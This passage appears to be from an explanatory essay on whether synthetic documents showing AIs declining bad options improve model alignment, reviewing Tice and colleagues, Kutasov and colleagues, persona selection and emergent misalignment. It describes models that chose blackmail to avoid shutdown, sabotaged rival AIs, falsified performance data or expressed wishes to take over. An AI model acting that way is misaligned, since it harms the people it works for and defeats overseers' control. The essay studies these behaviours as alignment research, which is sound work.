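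Models differ from the children in the museum most in their prior knowledge. A large model has already learned that falsifying records is wrong, and training on text it already predicts well changes it very little. In example B, almost any helpful character would explain a refund patiently, so training has little to correct. In example A, the model may assign substantial probability to several actions once the system notices that it can edit the date. Training on the refusal makes refusing more probable, much as the refusal shifts the odds in the likelihood-ratio argument.

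This favours examples at the boundary, but only if the outcome is in doubt. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe research that an AI system carried out on very small models. They point out that training does little to make a model use earlier information if nearby words usually reveal the answer. If every AI in a collection of examples declines, a model could learn to predict the refusal from the style of the document without connecting it to the manager's trust.

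### Can a model compare two documents?

The children who learned about carrot gardens did much better when they could see all the pictures together. When a language model predicts a word, it can directly use earlier text in its *context window*, the stretch of text it can process at once. Other documents can affect the prediction only through the changes that training on them has already made to the model's parameters.

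Models can nevertheless connect information from separate documents. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while another asked what xyz did. A 2.8-billion-parameter model answered new questions better when it had seen a correct definition than when it had seen none.

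Each definition also began with one of two random strings, one always used for correct definitions and the other always for false ones. When the model later trained on new definitions, it learned more from those that began with the string for correct ones. If models treat fiction as a poor guide to other text, they might likewise learn less from stories about good AIs than from documents that look factual, though the experiment didn't test this.

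Contrast between separate texts may sometimes be enough. *Contrast Matters* (2026) trained models to use examples in their prompts. One training set included prompts that mixed examples similar to the question with dissimilar ones, while another kept the two kinds in separate prompts. In one comparison, the separate prompts worked as well as the mixed ones at low and medium levels of similarity. The paper still argues for contrast within a prompt, because a model trained on separate prompts could learn to copy every example or ignore them all. Putting both options in one document, as example A does, is therefore the safer choice.

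### Acting on a description

These human findings don't explain why a text about another AI should affect what a model does. One possible explanation is that the model learns from the text how an AI behaves and later acts accordingly.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin. They then had the model answer questions as each chatbot without first writing out any reasoning.

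Repeating a single description 300 times had no clear effect. The model did the right thing at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference Berglund and colleagues attribute to noise. With 300 different paraphrases, it succeeded 17% of the time. Even small models could recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them. The task was harder when the model had to combine two documents, one saying that a company called Latent made Pangolin and another saying that Pangolin spoke German, and the best model succeeded 9% of the time. Today's much larger models would probably do better, but the results suggest that a developer should describe good conduct in many different ways.

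Another experiment shows how descriptions could interact with reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded models for writing positive film reviews and gave a much larger reward for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A control model trained without those descriptions never found the larger reward. Documents can therefore make an action, which could be good or bad, easier for later training to find and reinforce.

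### Inferring a character

The other possibility is that documents change which character the model plays. Marks and colleagues call this the *persona selection model*. It predicts that training on any example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

This helps explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly adds security flaws is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training favours a malicious character. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the same training examples, they don't have this broad effect, because writing the code then shows only that the assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare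 this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Characters with different motives can refuse in the same way, so if persona selection is right, the circumstances and reasons a document gives matter as much to what a model learns as the refusal itself. Marks and colleagues treat learning from descriptions as part of the same process, since a description is also evidence about the Assistant.

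In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on examples of unsafe advice or flattery in one subject and tested them in others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate of bad answers in the trained subject predicted the rate in another subject, and roughly the same line fit all the models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so less spread usually meant less learning in the original subject. Training only the last few layers of the network did reduce the spread of unsafe advice. The study tested only bad traits, but if good ones behave the same way, training a model to be honest about records should also make it somewhat more honest elsewhere.

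Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models to do things such as mention goblins, each under one of 15 instructions about what kind of assistant to be. They measured how far each instruction moved the model's internal state from its usual one. The further the state moved, the more the new habit stayed confined to that instruction, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. By analogy, a story about an AI bookkeeper might influence an assistant more than a story about a rogue AI in space, much as children are thought to learn most from someone they consider similar to themselves.

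Persona selection may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. In that case, stories about good characters might improve how it plays the role without changing its aims.

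### Near misses as training data

Machine-learning researchers have tested near misses directly, mostly on tasks with clear right answers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Models can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, and one that saw nothing else was right 69% of the time.

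To prevent this, people edited one sentence in each pair just enough to change the answer. Researchers call the result *counterfactually augmented data*. After training on the original and edited pairs together, the model that saw only the second sentence fell to 44%. Models that saw both sentences did much better on edited pairs:

| Training examples | Correct on original pairs | Correct on edited pairs |
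|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |
| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |

Training on 8,300 examples that included near misses gave better results on edited pairs than training on 500,000 that didn't, but the test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models on data from other sources. Edited examples helped there, but no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and they sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases.

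Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Several features may determine the right answer, but an editor usually changes only one or two. If most editors reverse a sentence by adding "not", a model can learn to look for "not" and neglect the other ways sentences contradict each other. A collection of stories about falsified dates could likewise teach a model to be careful with dates but not with blackmail.

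The edits also don't have to be as small as possible. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that looser, more natural rewrites sometimes worked better than minimal ones for sentiment classification. The quality of the edits matters too. In *Macro* (2026), one method of generating edited examples improved accuracy on both test sets, while another reduced it on both. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), fine-tuning large language models on such data has received little attention.

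### Pairs of better and worse answers

Contrast is much more common in post-training. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a model receives two answers to the same request and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that the ideal result multiplies the model's original probability for each answer by

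(share among chosen answers ÷ share among rejected answers)^(1/β),

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The setting β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

Suppose β is 1, and 90% of the chosen answers are honest but only 10% of the rejected ones are. The odds of an honest answer rise 81-fold, because the ratio of an answer type's share among chosen answers to its share among rejected ones is 9 for honest answers and 1/9 for dishonest ones. If half of each group opens with a greeting, and greetings are unrelated to honesty, the odds of a greeting don't change. Shared features cancel out, as they do when Winston's program compares an arch with a near miss. Ordinary training on the chosen answers would teach the model to imitate both the honesty and the greetings.

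Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed the difference in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training a small Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold headings.

| Training | Average headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer answers with 2 headings to answers with 3 | 1.1 |
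| Prefer some answers with 3 headings to others with 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned "more headings" from the preference pairs and "about three headings" from imitation. Models normally learn from synthetic documents by imitation. When example A mentions changing the 11th to the 12th, imitation makes those words more probable too, and only the meaning of the surrounding text marks the change as wrong. The success of preference pairs is therefore weak evidence that choice-point documents will work.

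Researchers also disagree about how much the rejected answer matters. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen answers were reasonably good, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

Near-miss reasoning suggests that the chosen and rejected answers in a training pair should differ a lot in the feature that matters and little in everything else. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) scores sets of pairs by dividing the difference in quality by the differences in wording and probability. This score correlated at 0.59 with improvement on a test of chat answers, compared with 0.43 for the quality difference alone. In one poor set, the chosen answers always came from one model and the rejected ones from another. The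 two differed in style as well as quality, and models trained on them picked up habits such as using more emojis.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports poor results when the chosen answer scored only slightly higher than the rejected one, and *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found that wider gaps in quality worked better. The second paper suggests that automatic graders often misjudge answers of similar quality. These results don't contradict Huang and Goyal's, because two answers can be worded almost identically and still differ greatly in quality. For example, an honest record and a falsified one may differ by a single digit.

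Some recent safety work uses pairs of this kind. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines the boundary of proper refusal using requests on the same topic that differ only in intent. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests actions, using families of matched tasks in which some legitimate requests look dangerous and some malicious ones look routine. In one family, an agent refused to publish something it had permission to publish, then followed a harmless-looking request that led to public harassment. The researchers trained an add-on model to correct the agent's reasoning, which improved both performance on the legitimate tasks and safety on the malicious ones for all four underlying models. This is encouraging for using near misses to teach conduct, but the study compared the trained add-on with an untrained one, not with one trained on more examples of ordinary good behaviour.

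### Five predictions

The human studies and the machine-learning results together suggest five predictions about synthetic documents:

1. Refusals with reasons should work better than bare refusals, especially in situations unlike those in the documents. If removing the reasons from otherwise identical documents makes no difference, this prediction is wrong.
2. Choice-point documents should help most where good and bad motives would lead to different acts, as in a honeypot scenario. In everyday conversations, where an honest AI and a merely prudent one behave alike, diffuse portrayals should do about as well.
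3. Variety should matter more than quantity. Thousands of stories about falsified records should reduce falsification more than they reduce blackmail, and a smaller collection covering many kinds of wrongdoing should transfer better.
4. Documents in which an AI carries out a bad act should make a model's conduct worse, because training on text teaches imitation. Documents that name the same act and reject it should do much less harm, or none.
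5. Stories about an AI that resembles the assistant should change its behaviour more than stories about a very different kind of AI, even if both characters face the same choice and make it for the same reasons.

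## What happened when the two kinds of document were compared directly?

Tice and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. Models trained on their choice-point documents chose the bad option far less often than models trained on long stories about good AIs. But the documents and the stories differed in many ways besides whether they showed an AI declining an available bad action, and several of those differences could explain the result.

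### What the choice-point documents did

Tice and colleagues trained their main models from scratch, at about $35,000 each, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text, one on web text with most of the AI content filtered out, and one on ordinary web text plus the choice-point documents. The filter used keywords such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI" and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

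The researchers generated about 2,800 of these documents for each of 2,671 test questions. They told the writing models to emphasise how the AI's preferences led to its choice, and not to copy the wording of the test's options. In one example, written like a textbook chapter, an AI finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after its permissions ended. It reports the gap, and the chapter explains at length why the AI didn't build itself a back door.

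The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. "Matched" questions have documents about the same scenario, and "unmatched" questions are the other 1,503. In the last two columns, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Matched, before post-training | Unmatched, before post-training | Matched, after post-training | Unmatched, after post-training |
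|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Web text without most AI content | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary web text plus choice-point documents | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding choice-point documents helped much more. Documents about misbehaving AIs had a smaller and less consistent effect. General ability fell slightly, by an average of two to four percentage points across seven standard tests.

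Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse because its training data contained almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. Their documents often show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. That is the main argument for choice-point documents, but comparing these three models can't test it. The filtered model was trained without documents about good AIs of any kind, so its higher rate might only show that having some of these documents is better than having none.

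Post-training narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. When the prompt didn't describe the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on choice-point documents chose the bad option on 13% of matched questions, slightly more than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to their post-training data, which trained models to handle harmful requests from users and had little to do with AIs that deceive people or seek power.

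In the first version of the study, from December 2025, models seemed to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour after further training on harmless material. The drift disappeared when the researchers used much more data, and the models roughly kept the rates they had after post-training. However, the choice-point documents gave no clear protection against harmful training. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice made all the models broadly misaligned. All these results come from small models, and OpenAI later ran a larger test of the same documents.

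### The stories that did worse

The diffuse portrayals came from Hyperstition, a project that uses language models to write fiction about benevolent beings. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron describes 5,000 novel-length retellings of existing plots, each with a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Aaron borrowed the plots because language models are bad at ending a story at the right point. Tice and colleagues used 5,219 of these retellings, about 881 million tokens.

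Hyperstition's other collection is about an invented, angelic being. *Special Persona Training*, the project's next progress report, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, set in places such as ancient Egypt and Song dynasty China. In each story, the being acts on three principles from an Anthropic constitution. To avoid the bad reputation that AIs have in fiction, the writers planned to give a model many stories about a being without that reputation, then tell the model that it was such a being. Tice and colleagues represented the being with a new token that appeared nowhere else in the training data, so that it would have no earlier associations. Their training set had 28,872 of these stories, about 346 million tokens.

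Tice and colleagues added each collection to the midtraining of a separate model, where it made up 1% to 2% of the data. For comparison, they gave another model about 500 million tokens of choice-point documents. All three models otherwise learned from web text with most of its AI content removed.

The choice-point documents did substantially better than either set of stories. Tice and colleagues plot the rates in a chart, but their text on the stories gives only the ranking. The best-performing model is probably one they list elsewhere, which chose the bad option on 2.3% of matched questions and 0.8% of unmatched ones.

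Tice and colleagues call the results for the stories negative, with one partial exception. The model trained on stories about the invented being did better than the model trained on ordinary web text, provided the prompt told it that it was that being. But removing AI content by itself lowered the rate on matched questions from 45% to 31%, so the stories may have added little or nothing. The fairer comparison is with the filtered model, and the researchers claim no improvement over that.

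The comparison also took place before post-training. Choice-point documents lost some of their effect in post-training, especially when the model had read them only in midtraining. The model that probably won the comparison rose from 2.3% to 13% on matched questions after post-training, even with the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between documents and stories might therefore be smaller in a finished assistant.

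### Other explanations for the gap

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have done better mainly because they resembled the test. When the first results appeared on an online forum, one commenter made the same guess and was surprised that the stories hadn't worked better.

The unmatched questions only partly resolve this objection. The model trained on choice-point documents also did well on them, so it can't just have memorised the right action for each scenario. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in a recognisable style. In many of the published examples, the good option ends by accepting a downside, often after "even though", while the bad option ends with an excuse, often after "since". A model trained on thousands of documents about AIs accepting downsides might learn to pick the option that mentions one.

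Some evidence suggests that the test measures conduct as well as style. Fine-tuning models on harmful advice made them score much worse on the test and also give harmful answers to open questions. This doesn't show that every improvement in the score reflects better conduct.

The gap could also be explained by how much of each text describes behavior. Most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters, whereas the choice-point documents are almost entirely about what the AI did and why. In the same forum discussion, one of the study's authors estimated that the stories about the invented being had perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how to behave per token. If so, the stories' 346 million tokens contained about as much of it as 17 million tokens of choice-point documents, and the winning model was trained on about 500 million.

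The total amount of text is a less likely explanation, because the rewritten novels had more tokens than the choice-point documents. But there were only about 5,000 novels and hundreds of thousands of choice-point documents. The number of separate descriptions could matter too, since Berglund and colleagues' model learned more from paraphrases than from repetition.

The writers at Hyperstition also think density matters. *Special Persona Training* describes them as more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI its character. They suspect that their stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not nearly repetitive enough to train a model. They suggest that something closer to CocoMelon, a cartoon for toddlers, might work better. It would state over and over that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. Such a text would be very dense, but it wouldn't show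 anyone declining a bad action. If it worked as well as the choice-point documents, density would be a better explanation than declining.

The documents also differed in their stakes and characters. The choice-point documents are about AIs that could deceive their developers or gain power, like the AIs in the test. The stories mostly have lower stakes, and the good character often has a supporting role. Tice and colleagues suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to apply lessons from gentle fiction to high-stakes decisions. Larger models might learn more from the same stories.

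It's unclear whether the stories lacked choice points. Aaron planned for the invented being to keep its principles "despite pressure to do otherwise". But the writers had trouble with principles such as avoiding racism and reducing existential risk, because the obvious stories needed a villain, such as a racist or a "Doctor Apocalypse". In such stories, the villain has the bad intentions and the good being only has to oppose them. A reader of the progress report suggested letting the AI make explicit choices, including some where the bad option is easy or the pressure to take it is strong. This would add refusals while keeping the long fictional form.

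Tice and colleagues say their results suggest that "targeted demonstrations outperform general depictions of good role models", but that more research is needed. "Targeted" is the right word, because it covers the documents' subject, density and stakes as well as the declining. The comparison is good evidence that a developer who wants to improve behaviour in particular high-stakes situations should write short documents about those situations, but only weak evidence that a document teaches more because the AI in it turns down a bad option.

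### Did the documents change the model's character?

If the choice-point documents gave the models a generally better character, the change should also appear outside high-stakes decisions. Tice and colleagues looked for it with a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model chooses what to tell a person who wants to destroy somebody's business in revenge. Two of the four answers suggest peaceful responses, and the other two suggest hacking and spreading rumours.

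Before post-training, the model trained with choice-point documents scored lower on Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) and psychopathy than the model trained on ordinary web text. The models barely differed on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have had a fairly narrow effect. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits.

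The documents therefore seem to have taught the models what an AI does when it could deceive people or take power, but not much about what an AI is like the rest of the time. Diffuse portrayals might teach that better, since they show ordinary conduct in many settings. Tice and colleagues describe the effect of the stories only on the high-stakes questions, where choice-point documents had the best chance of outperforming diffuse ones.

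### Teaching compassion without a refusal

Documents can also change a model's answers without showing a refusal. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make models more compassionate towards animals. They chose this value partly because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new documents easier to see.

The researchers had a language model write about 2,500 memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar texts in which organisations that take animal welfare into account get better results. One memo to a city planning commission claims that well-trained AI assistants come to feel empathy for other species, then describes a park that reduced the displacement of urban foxes. The documents never instruct the reader to care about animals, and none of the published examples shows an AI declining a bad option. Most don't portray a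 particular AI, so they are even less like example A than example B is.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested it on 26 questions. In one, a user asks how to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. Another language model judged each answer on criteria such as whether it considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives.

The researchers trained one model on the documents and another on about the same number of question-and-answer pairs, in which an assistant responds compassionately to questions about animals. They then trained both models on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

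| Ordinary conversations added | Score after documents | Score after question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model learned from about 27 times as many tokens of documents (5.12 million) as of answers (0.19 million), so the large gap in the first row doesn't show that documents are a better format. The gap also almost disappeared after 5,000 ordinary conversations.

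For a fairer estimate of what the animal documents taught, Brazilek and Tidmarsh added a second control, using the same method to produce documents about urban density, a topic with similar political associations. After further training on 5,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for the model trained on urban density documents. This 11-point gap suggests that the animal documents still had some effect, even though their advantage over the question-and-answer pairs had gone by then. The model trained on animal documents also gave more compassionate answers about people.

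In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants and another on documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first model was noticeably more compassionate. This supports the prediction that a model learns more from characters who resemble the assistant it will become.

These results count against the claim that a document must show a refusal in order to teach a value. They can't show which kind of document teaches better, because none of the models were trained on choice-point documents. The test was also close to the training data, since the documents repeatedly mention animal welfare and the test rewards answers that bring it up. A question about foxes also doesn't tempt the model to be cruel. The documents made no significant difference on standard tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept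 correction, and resistance to users who try to get around safety training. Diffuse documents may teach a model to raise a concern without preparing it to give something up.

A side experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh raises another doubt about the comparison between documents and stories. They gave the same templates to three writing models, then trained a separate model on 1,000 documents from each. The scores were 46.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the writer, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast. Each score comes from a single training run, but a gap of eight or nine points between Gemini and the other two is a good reason to use the same writer for every document in a comparison. The choice-point documents and the Hyperstition stories, however, came from different teams with different methods.

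### The missing experiment

Nobody in these studies changed only whether the AI has a bad option and declines it. To do that, researchers could write several versions of the same document. The bookkeeping system from example A could appear in three:

| Version | Arrival dates | What the system does after missing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The software locks every date | Writes to the manager to explain the late invoice |
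| Open | Anyone can edit them, and nobody checks | Writes to the manager to explain the late invoice |
| Declined | Anyone can edit them, and nobody checks | Notices that it could change the date, leaves it alone, and writes to the manager to explain the late invoice |

In all three versions, the manager can see how many invoices were on time, because the software calculates this from the dates. The system therefore can't hide the missed target by keeping quiet, and in the closed version it can't hide it at all. The firm, the target, the risk of replacement and the system's reason for being open with the manager would stay the same. The closed and open versions would include a harmless extra sentence, such as one about how the software sorts invoices, to make all three equally long. One language model would write all the documents, and each scenario would appear in every version. A fourth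 set of documents, about boiler repair and with no AI in it, would provide a baseline for measuring how much each version taught.

If the declined version worked best, the benefit would come from putting the refusal into words. If the open and declined versions worked equally well and both beat the closed one, the document would need to give the AI a real opportunity to do wrong but wouldn't need to dwell on it. If all three worked equally well, the advantage that Tice and colleagues found would probably come from density, stakes or similarity to the test.

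The scenarios would need to cover many kinds of wrongdoing, and the tests would need to include kinds that none of the documents mention. Two-option questions wouldn't be enough, so the tests would also need honeypot scenarios to check whether a model resists temptation when it has a task to complete, and everyday requests to check whether it had become less useful or more suspicious.

The experiment should also use small amounts of text. In Tice and colleagues' comparison, the best model probably chose the bad option on fewer than 1% of the unmatched questions, which leaves almost no room to detect an improvement from better documents. They also found that rates usually settled early in midtraining, so a much smaller set of documents might have been enough. Training models on several amounts of text would show which version teaches fastest.

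Each condition would need several training runs. Tice and colleagues trained one model on each dataset, and their error bars show how much the results varied with the wording of the questions, not how much they would vary if they trained the model again. Testing three versions at three amounts of text, with three runs of each combination, would require 27 models, plus a few controls.

This would be affordable, because the documents work even when they are added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added a final billion tokens of training, half of it choice-point documents, the misalignment rate on matched questions fell from 45% to 0.9%. That stage is about 0.2% of the whole training run, so its proportional cost would be around $65. Post-training might add a few hundred dollars per model. All 27 models together would cost less than training one from scratch.

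A further experiment could separate the effect of declining from the effect of density, meaning how much of the text is about the AI's conduct. Researchers would write both the closed and declined versions as short reports and as long stories, with the same number of tokens about the AI's conduct in each dataset. If the long stories with refusals did as well as the short reports with refusals, the Hyperstition stories probably did badly because they contained too little about how the good character behaves, not because they were fiction.

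## Is it the declining that teaches, or the reasons given for it?

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on two sets of conversations in which the assistant had a chance to do something unethical and didn't take it. The set in which the assistant reasoned more about the ethics of its choice reduced the model's misbehaviour much further. Other experiments also suggest that the reasons matter more than the refusal in conversations. The evidence from documents is less clear.

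### Ten thousand refusals

An obvious way to stop an AI from failing honeypot tests is to train it on similar scenarios in which it behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of such scenarios, including some in which the assistant could sabotage a rival AI. They collected the model's own answers and had a second model discard any in which the assistant acted unethically. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining conversations, but its average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

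Next, the researchers collected answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to guide the model. They tried separate instructions about honesty, transparency, deference to humans and several other qualities, but a single instruction combining these qualities worked best. It told the model to admit uncertainty, avoid deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the answers. The rate fell to about 3%.

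The table also includes conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Declined honeypots, ordinary answers (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Declined honeypots, answers written under the best instruction (29 million tokens) | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
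| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

The number of examples doesn't explain the difference between the ordinary and improved answers, because the results changed little when each dataset had exactly 8,000 conversations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions".

But the extra instruction changed more than the reasons. It also told the model how to behave, so the improved answers probably contained more open objections and more deference to people. They may also have taught more because the model was less likely to give them on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 already avoided the bad action in 78% of test cases and was likely to give the ordinary answers anyway, so training on them had little to change.

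Another of the instructions fits this second explanation. It told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and the researchers left it in the training conversations, followed by well-behaved answers. They report that this lowers misalignment further, because the instruction normally makes bad behaviour more likely. A good answer is more surprising after such an instruction, so the model has more to learn from it.

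### What a reasoned refusal adds

Kutasov and colleagues published an excerpt of each kind. In the ordinary one, an AI assesses damage to fishing boats and is about to compete with another system for all the repair work in the region. In emails, staff suggest sabotaging the competitor. The AI spends most of the excerpt explaining why the competitor's hasty inspections are dangerous. It then rejects sabotage in one sentence, saying this would "compromise my integrity and potentially create unpredictable risks".

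The improved excerpt comes from the conversation in which an AI refuses to alter the data used to judge its performance. The AI calls the change falsification, says it opposes deception, and adds that the people it works with also know the measure is unfair. It then plans to finish the urgent work, document the problem, state its position and look for a proper way to object.

The ordinary refusal already names the bad action and gives a brief reason. The improved one gives more reasons, though not all of them are ethical. One is a company email threatening termination for unauthorised changes. The improved refusal also shows what an AI with a legitimate complaint can do instead of cheating, which the ordinary one mostly leaves out.

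Many ordinary answers may not have mentioned the bad option at all. Kutasov and colleagues say the improved answers more often reasoned about ethics "rather than simply ignoring the possibility" of misbehaving, so some of the ordinary answers resemble a story in which the bookkeeping system could edit the dates but never mentions it. The fall from 15% to 3% could come partly from mentioning the bad option, and only partly from the reasons for rejecting it. This makes the experiment weaker evidence against choice-point documents than it first appears, because the less successful set didn't consistently show an AI noticing a bad option and turning it down.

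### Removing the refusal and keeping the reason

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each of 256 answers to harmful requests into a refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned models on the refusals alone, the explanations alone or both together, always mixed with 1,024 ordinary conversations.

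The tests included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to blow up a balloon, and harmful requests designed to get around safety training. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Answers used in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 46% | 25% |
| Explanation only | 65% | 20% |
| Refusal and explanation | 40% | 21% |

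The explanations alone made the model about as safe as the full answers and much better at recognising harmless requests. A second model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern. All three versions of Llama answered at most 6% of plainly harmful requests, so these differences appeared only in harder cases.

Refusals may have done badly because they were repetitive. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the model answered only 45% of the harmless requests, almost as few as when a refusal came before each explanation. Varying the wording of the refusals helped, but explanations alone still worked better. A model trained on the same opening after every alarming word can learn to respond to the word and ignore the rest of the request.

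The explanations worked better when they named the act. Llama answered 75% of the harmless requests after training on explanations such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", compared with 63% when the explanations referred only to "this kind of behavior". With the specific explanations, it also answered slightly more of the plainly harmful requests. These results give some support for describing the bad action in a choice-point document, since the reader needs to know what the reason applies to.

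In these refusals, unlike in example A, the user wants the harmful thing and the assistant gains nothing from it. Kim and Kim's result is about recognising harm, whereas a honeypot tests whether a model will accept a loss to avoid causing it.

Reasoning from principles may also help models apply principles they haven't seen before. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason this way. The model did better on unfamiliar principles than one trained with Constitutional AI, an older method in which a model critiques and revises answers according to written principles.

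### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

In Anthropic's advice conversations, the user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant has no temptation of its own to resist. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of reasoned refusals.

In one published conversation, Claude advises a security specialist at a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule the company introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the specialist asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude won't name a figure, because people who know the grid should make that decision. It asks what caused the earlier failure and suggests ways to speed up approval, such as agreeing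 in advance on responses to particular attacks.

The success of this dataset counts against the idea that a model has to see an AI resist temptation, because the assistant in these conversations isn't declining a bad action that would benefit it. But the conversations are more specific than diffuse portrayals. Each one is about a definite, tempting option, and the assistant explains what is wrong with it and what to do instead. They resemble choice-point documents, except that somebody else has to make the choice.

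The advice may also have worked because the cases are hard. Few readers need an explanation of why an AI shouldn't sabotage its competitor, but it isn't obvious how much a power company should let software do without approval. If worked examples help most when the learner couldn't have supplied the steps, hard cases should teach more. Another possible reason, on the persona selection view, is that a character who patiently gives people honest advice about difficult choices is unlikely to be a blackmailer.

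The advice training used conversations about other people's bad options, and the model learned from them to write out and reject its own. Blackmail transcripts from before and after the training show the change. Before it, a model that chose blackmail called the plan an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its goal. Afterwards, the model listed five options, starting with blackmail. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and spreading news of the affair as gossip, and it accepted the shutdown as the company's legitimate decision.

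That reasoning may not be what controls the behaviour. One commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post about Anthropic's work, objected that the tests can't show whether the model has adopted the intended values or something that only coincides with them in these scenarios. Some evidence does suggest a broader change. The model trained on advice did best on a wider automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on honeypots did not improve results on it.

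The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude first wrote each answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, and a fresh copy then rewrote it with the relevant section in view. Without this rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The unrewritten answers also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, so they presumably included reasons too. Giving just any explanation is therefore not enough, much as the weaker students in Chi's study gained little from restating the steps of a solution. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, changed the recommendations, or done both.

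### The same demonstrations, different lessons

The motive behind a bare refusal is ambiguous. Li and colleagues showed the same problem with conversations they wrote in which an assistant expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses.

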